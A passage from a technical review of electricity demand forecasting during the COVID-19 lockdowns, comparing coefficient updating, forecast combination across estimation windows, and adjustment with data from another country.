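In Nikseresht's comparison, a Kalman-updated additive model was similarly stable. Its New England error was 2.61% in 2008 and 2.63% in 2009, while the error of the boosted trees without recent loads almost doubled. But the additive model was less accurate than the trees with recent loads in both years.

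Updating the coefficients should beat a fixed dummy when the effect keeps changing, when several coefficients move, or when no event suggests a date for the break. But it responds slowly to a sudden fall, and it assumes that the latest coefficients will persist. For a forecast a year ahead, that assumption is as risky as a permanent dummy.

### Combining models with different memories

Ziel combined many forecasts in a competition held about ten months after the first lockdowns. The task was to predict one city's hourly load 17 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days, starting on 18 January 2021. He fitted autoregressions, exponential smoothing models, additive models and lasso regressions to the latest 28, 56, 77, 119, 210, 393, 758 and 1,123 days of data.

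At the start of the competition, the five shorter windows contained no data from before late June 2020, by which time the sharpest effects of the shutdown had passed. The three longer ones included data from before the pandemic and were long enough to estimate annual effects. An algorithm then combined the forecasts separately for each hour ahead, giving more weight to models that had recently done well.

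The system came third, and the organisers found no significant difference among the top three. The result also depended on the rest of the system, including its treatment of holidays and weather, so it does not show how much the different windows contributed. The lasso regressions, which contained no dummies for a structural break, were the most accurate individual models.

Combining forecasts from different estimation windows suits a slow and incomplete recovery like the one in this city. A permanent dummy starting in March 2020 would have averaged the lowest demand during lockdown with the partial recovery, and the model would have needed more dummies to track the rise in demand. A combination can instead shift weight between windows without needing a date for each stage of the recovery.

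Combining forecasts works less well immediately after a break. The weights in Ziel's system are positive and add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If every model predicts too much load, the combined forecast will also be too high, whatever the weights. Obst and colleagues used a similar method and avoided this problem by adding the Saturday model, which forecast too little load. That model was inaccurate on its own, but including it lowered the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

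In the first days of a lockdown, there is little or no data for estimating the fall in demand with a break dummy, so information from elsewhere is more useful. On 16 and 17 March 2020, the French model adjusted with Italian data had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the drifting model with a break and 3,005 MW for the original model. Its advantage did not last, because Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand.
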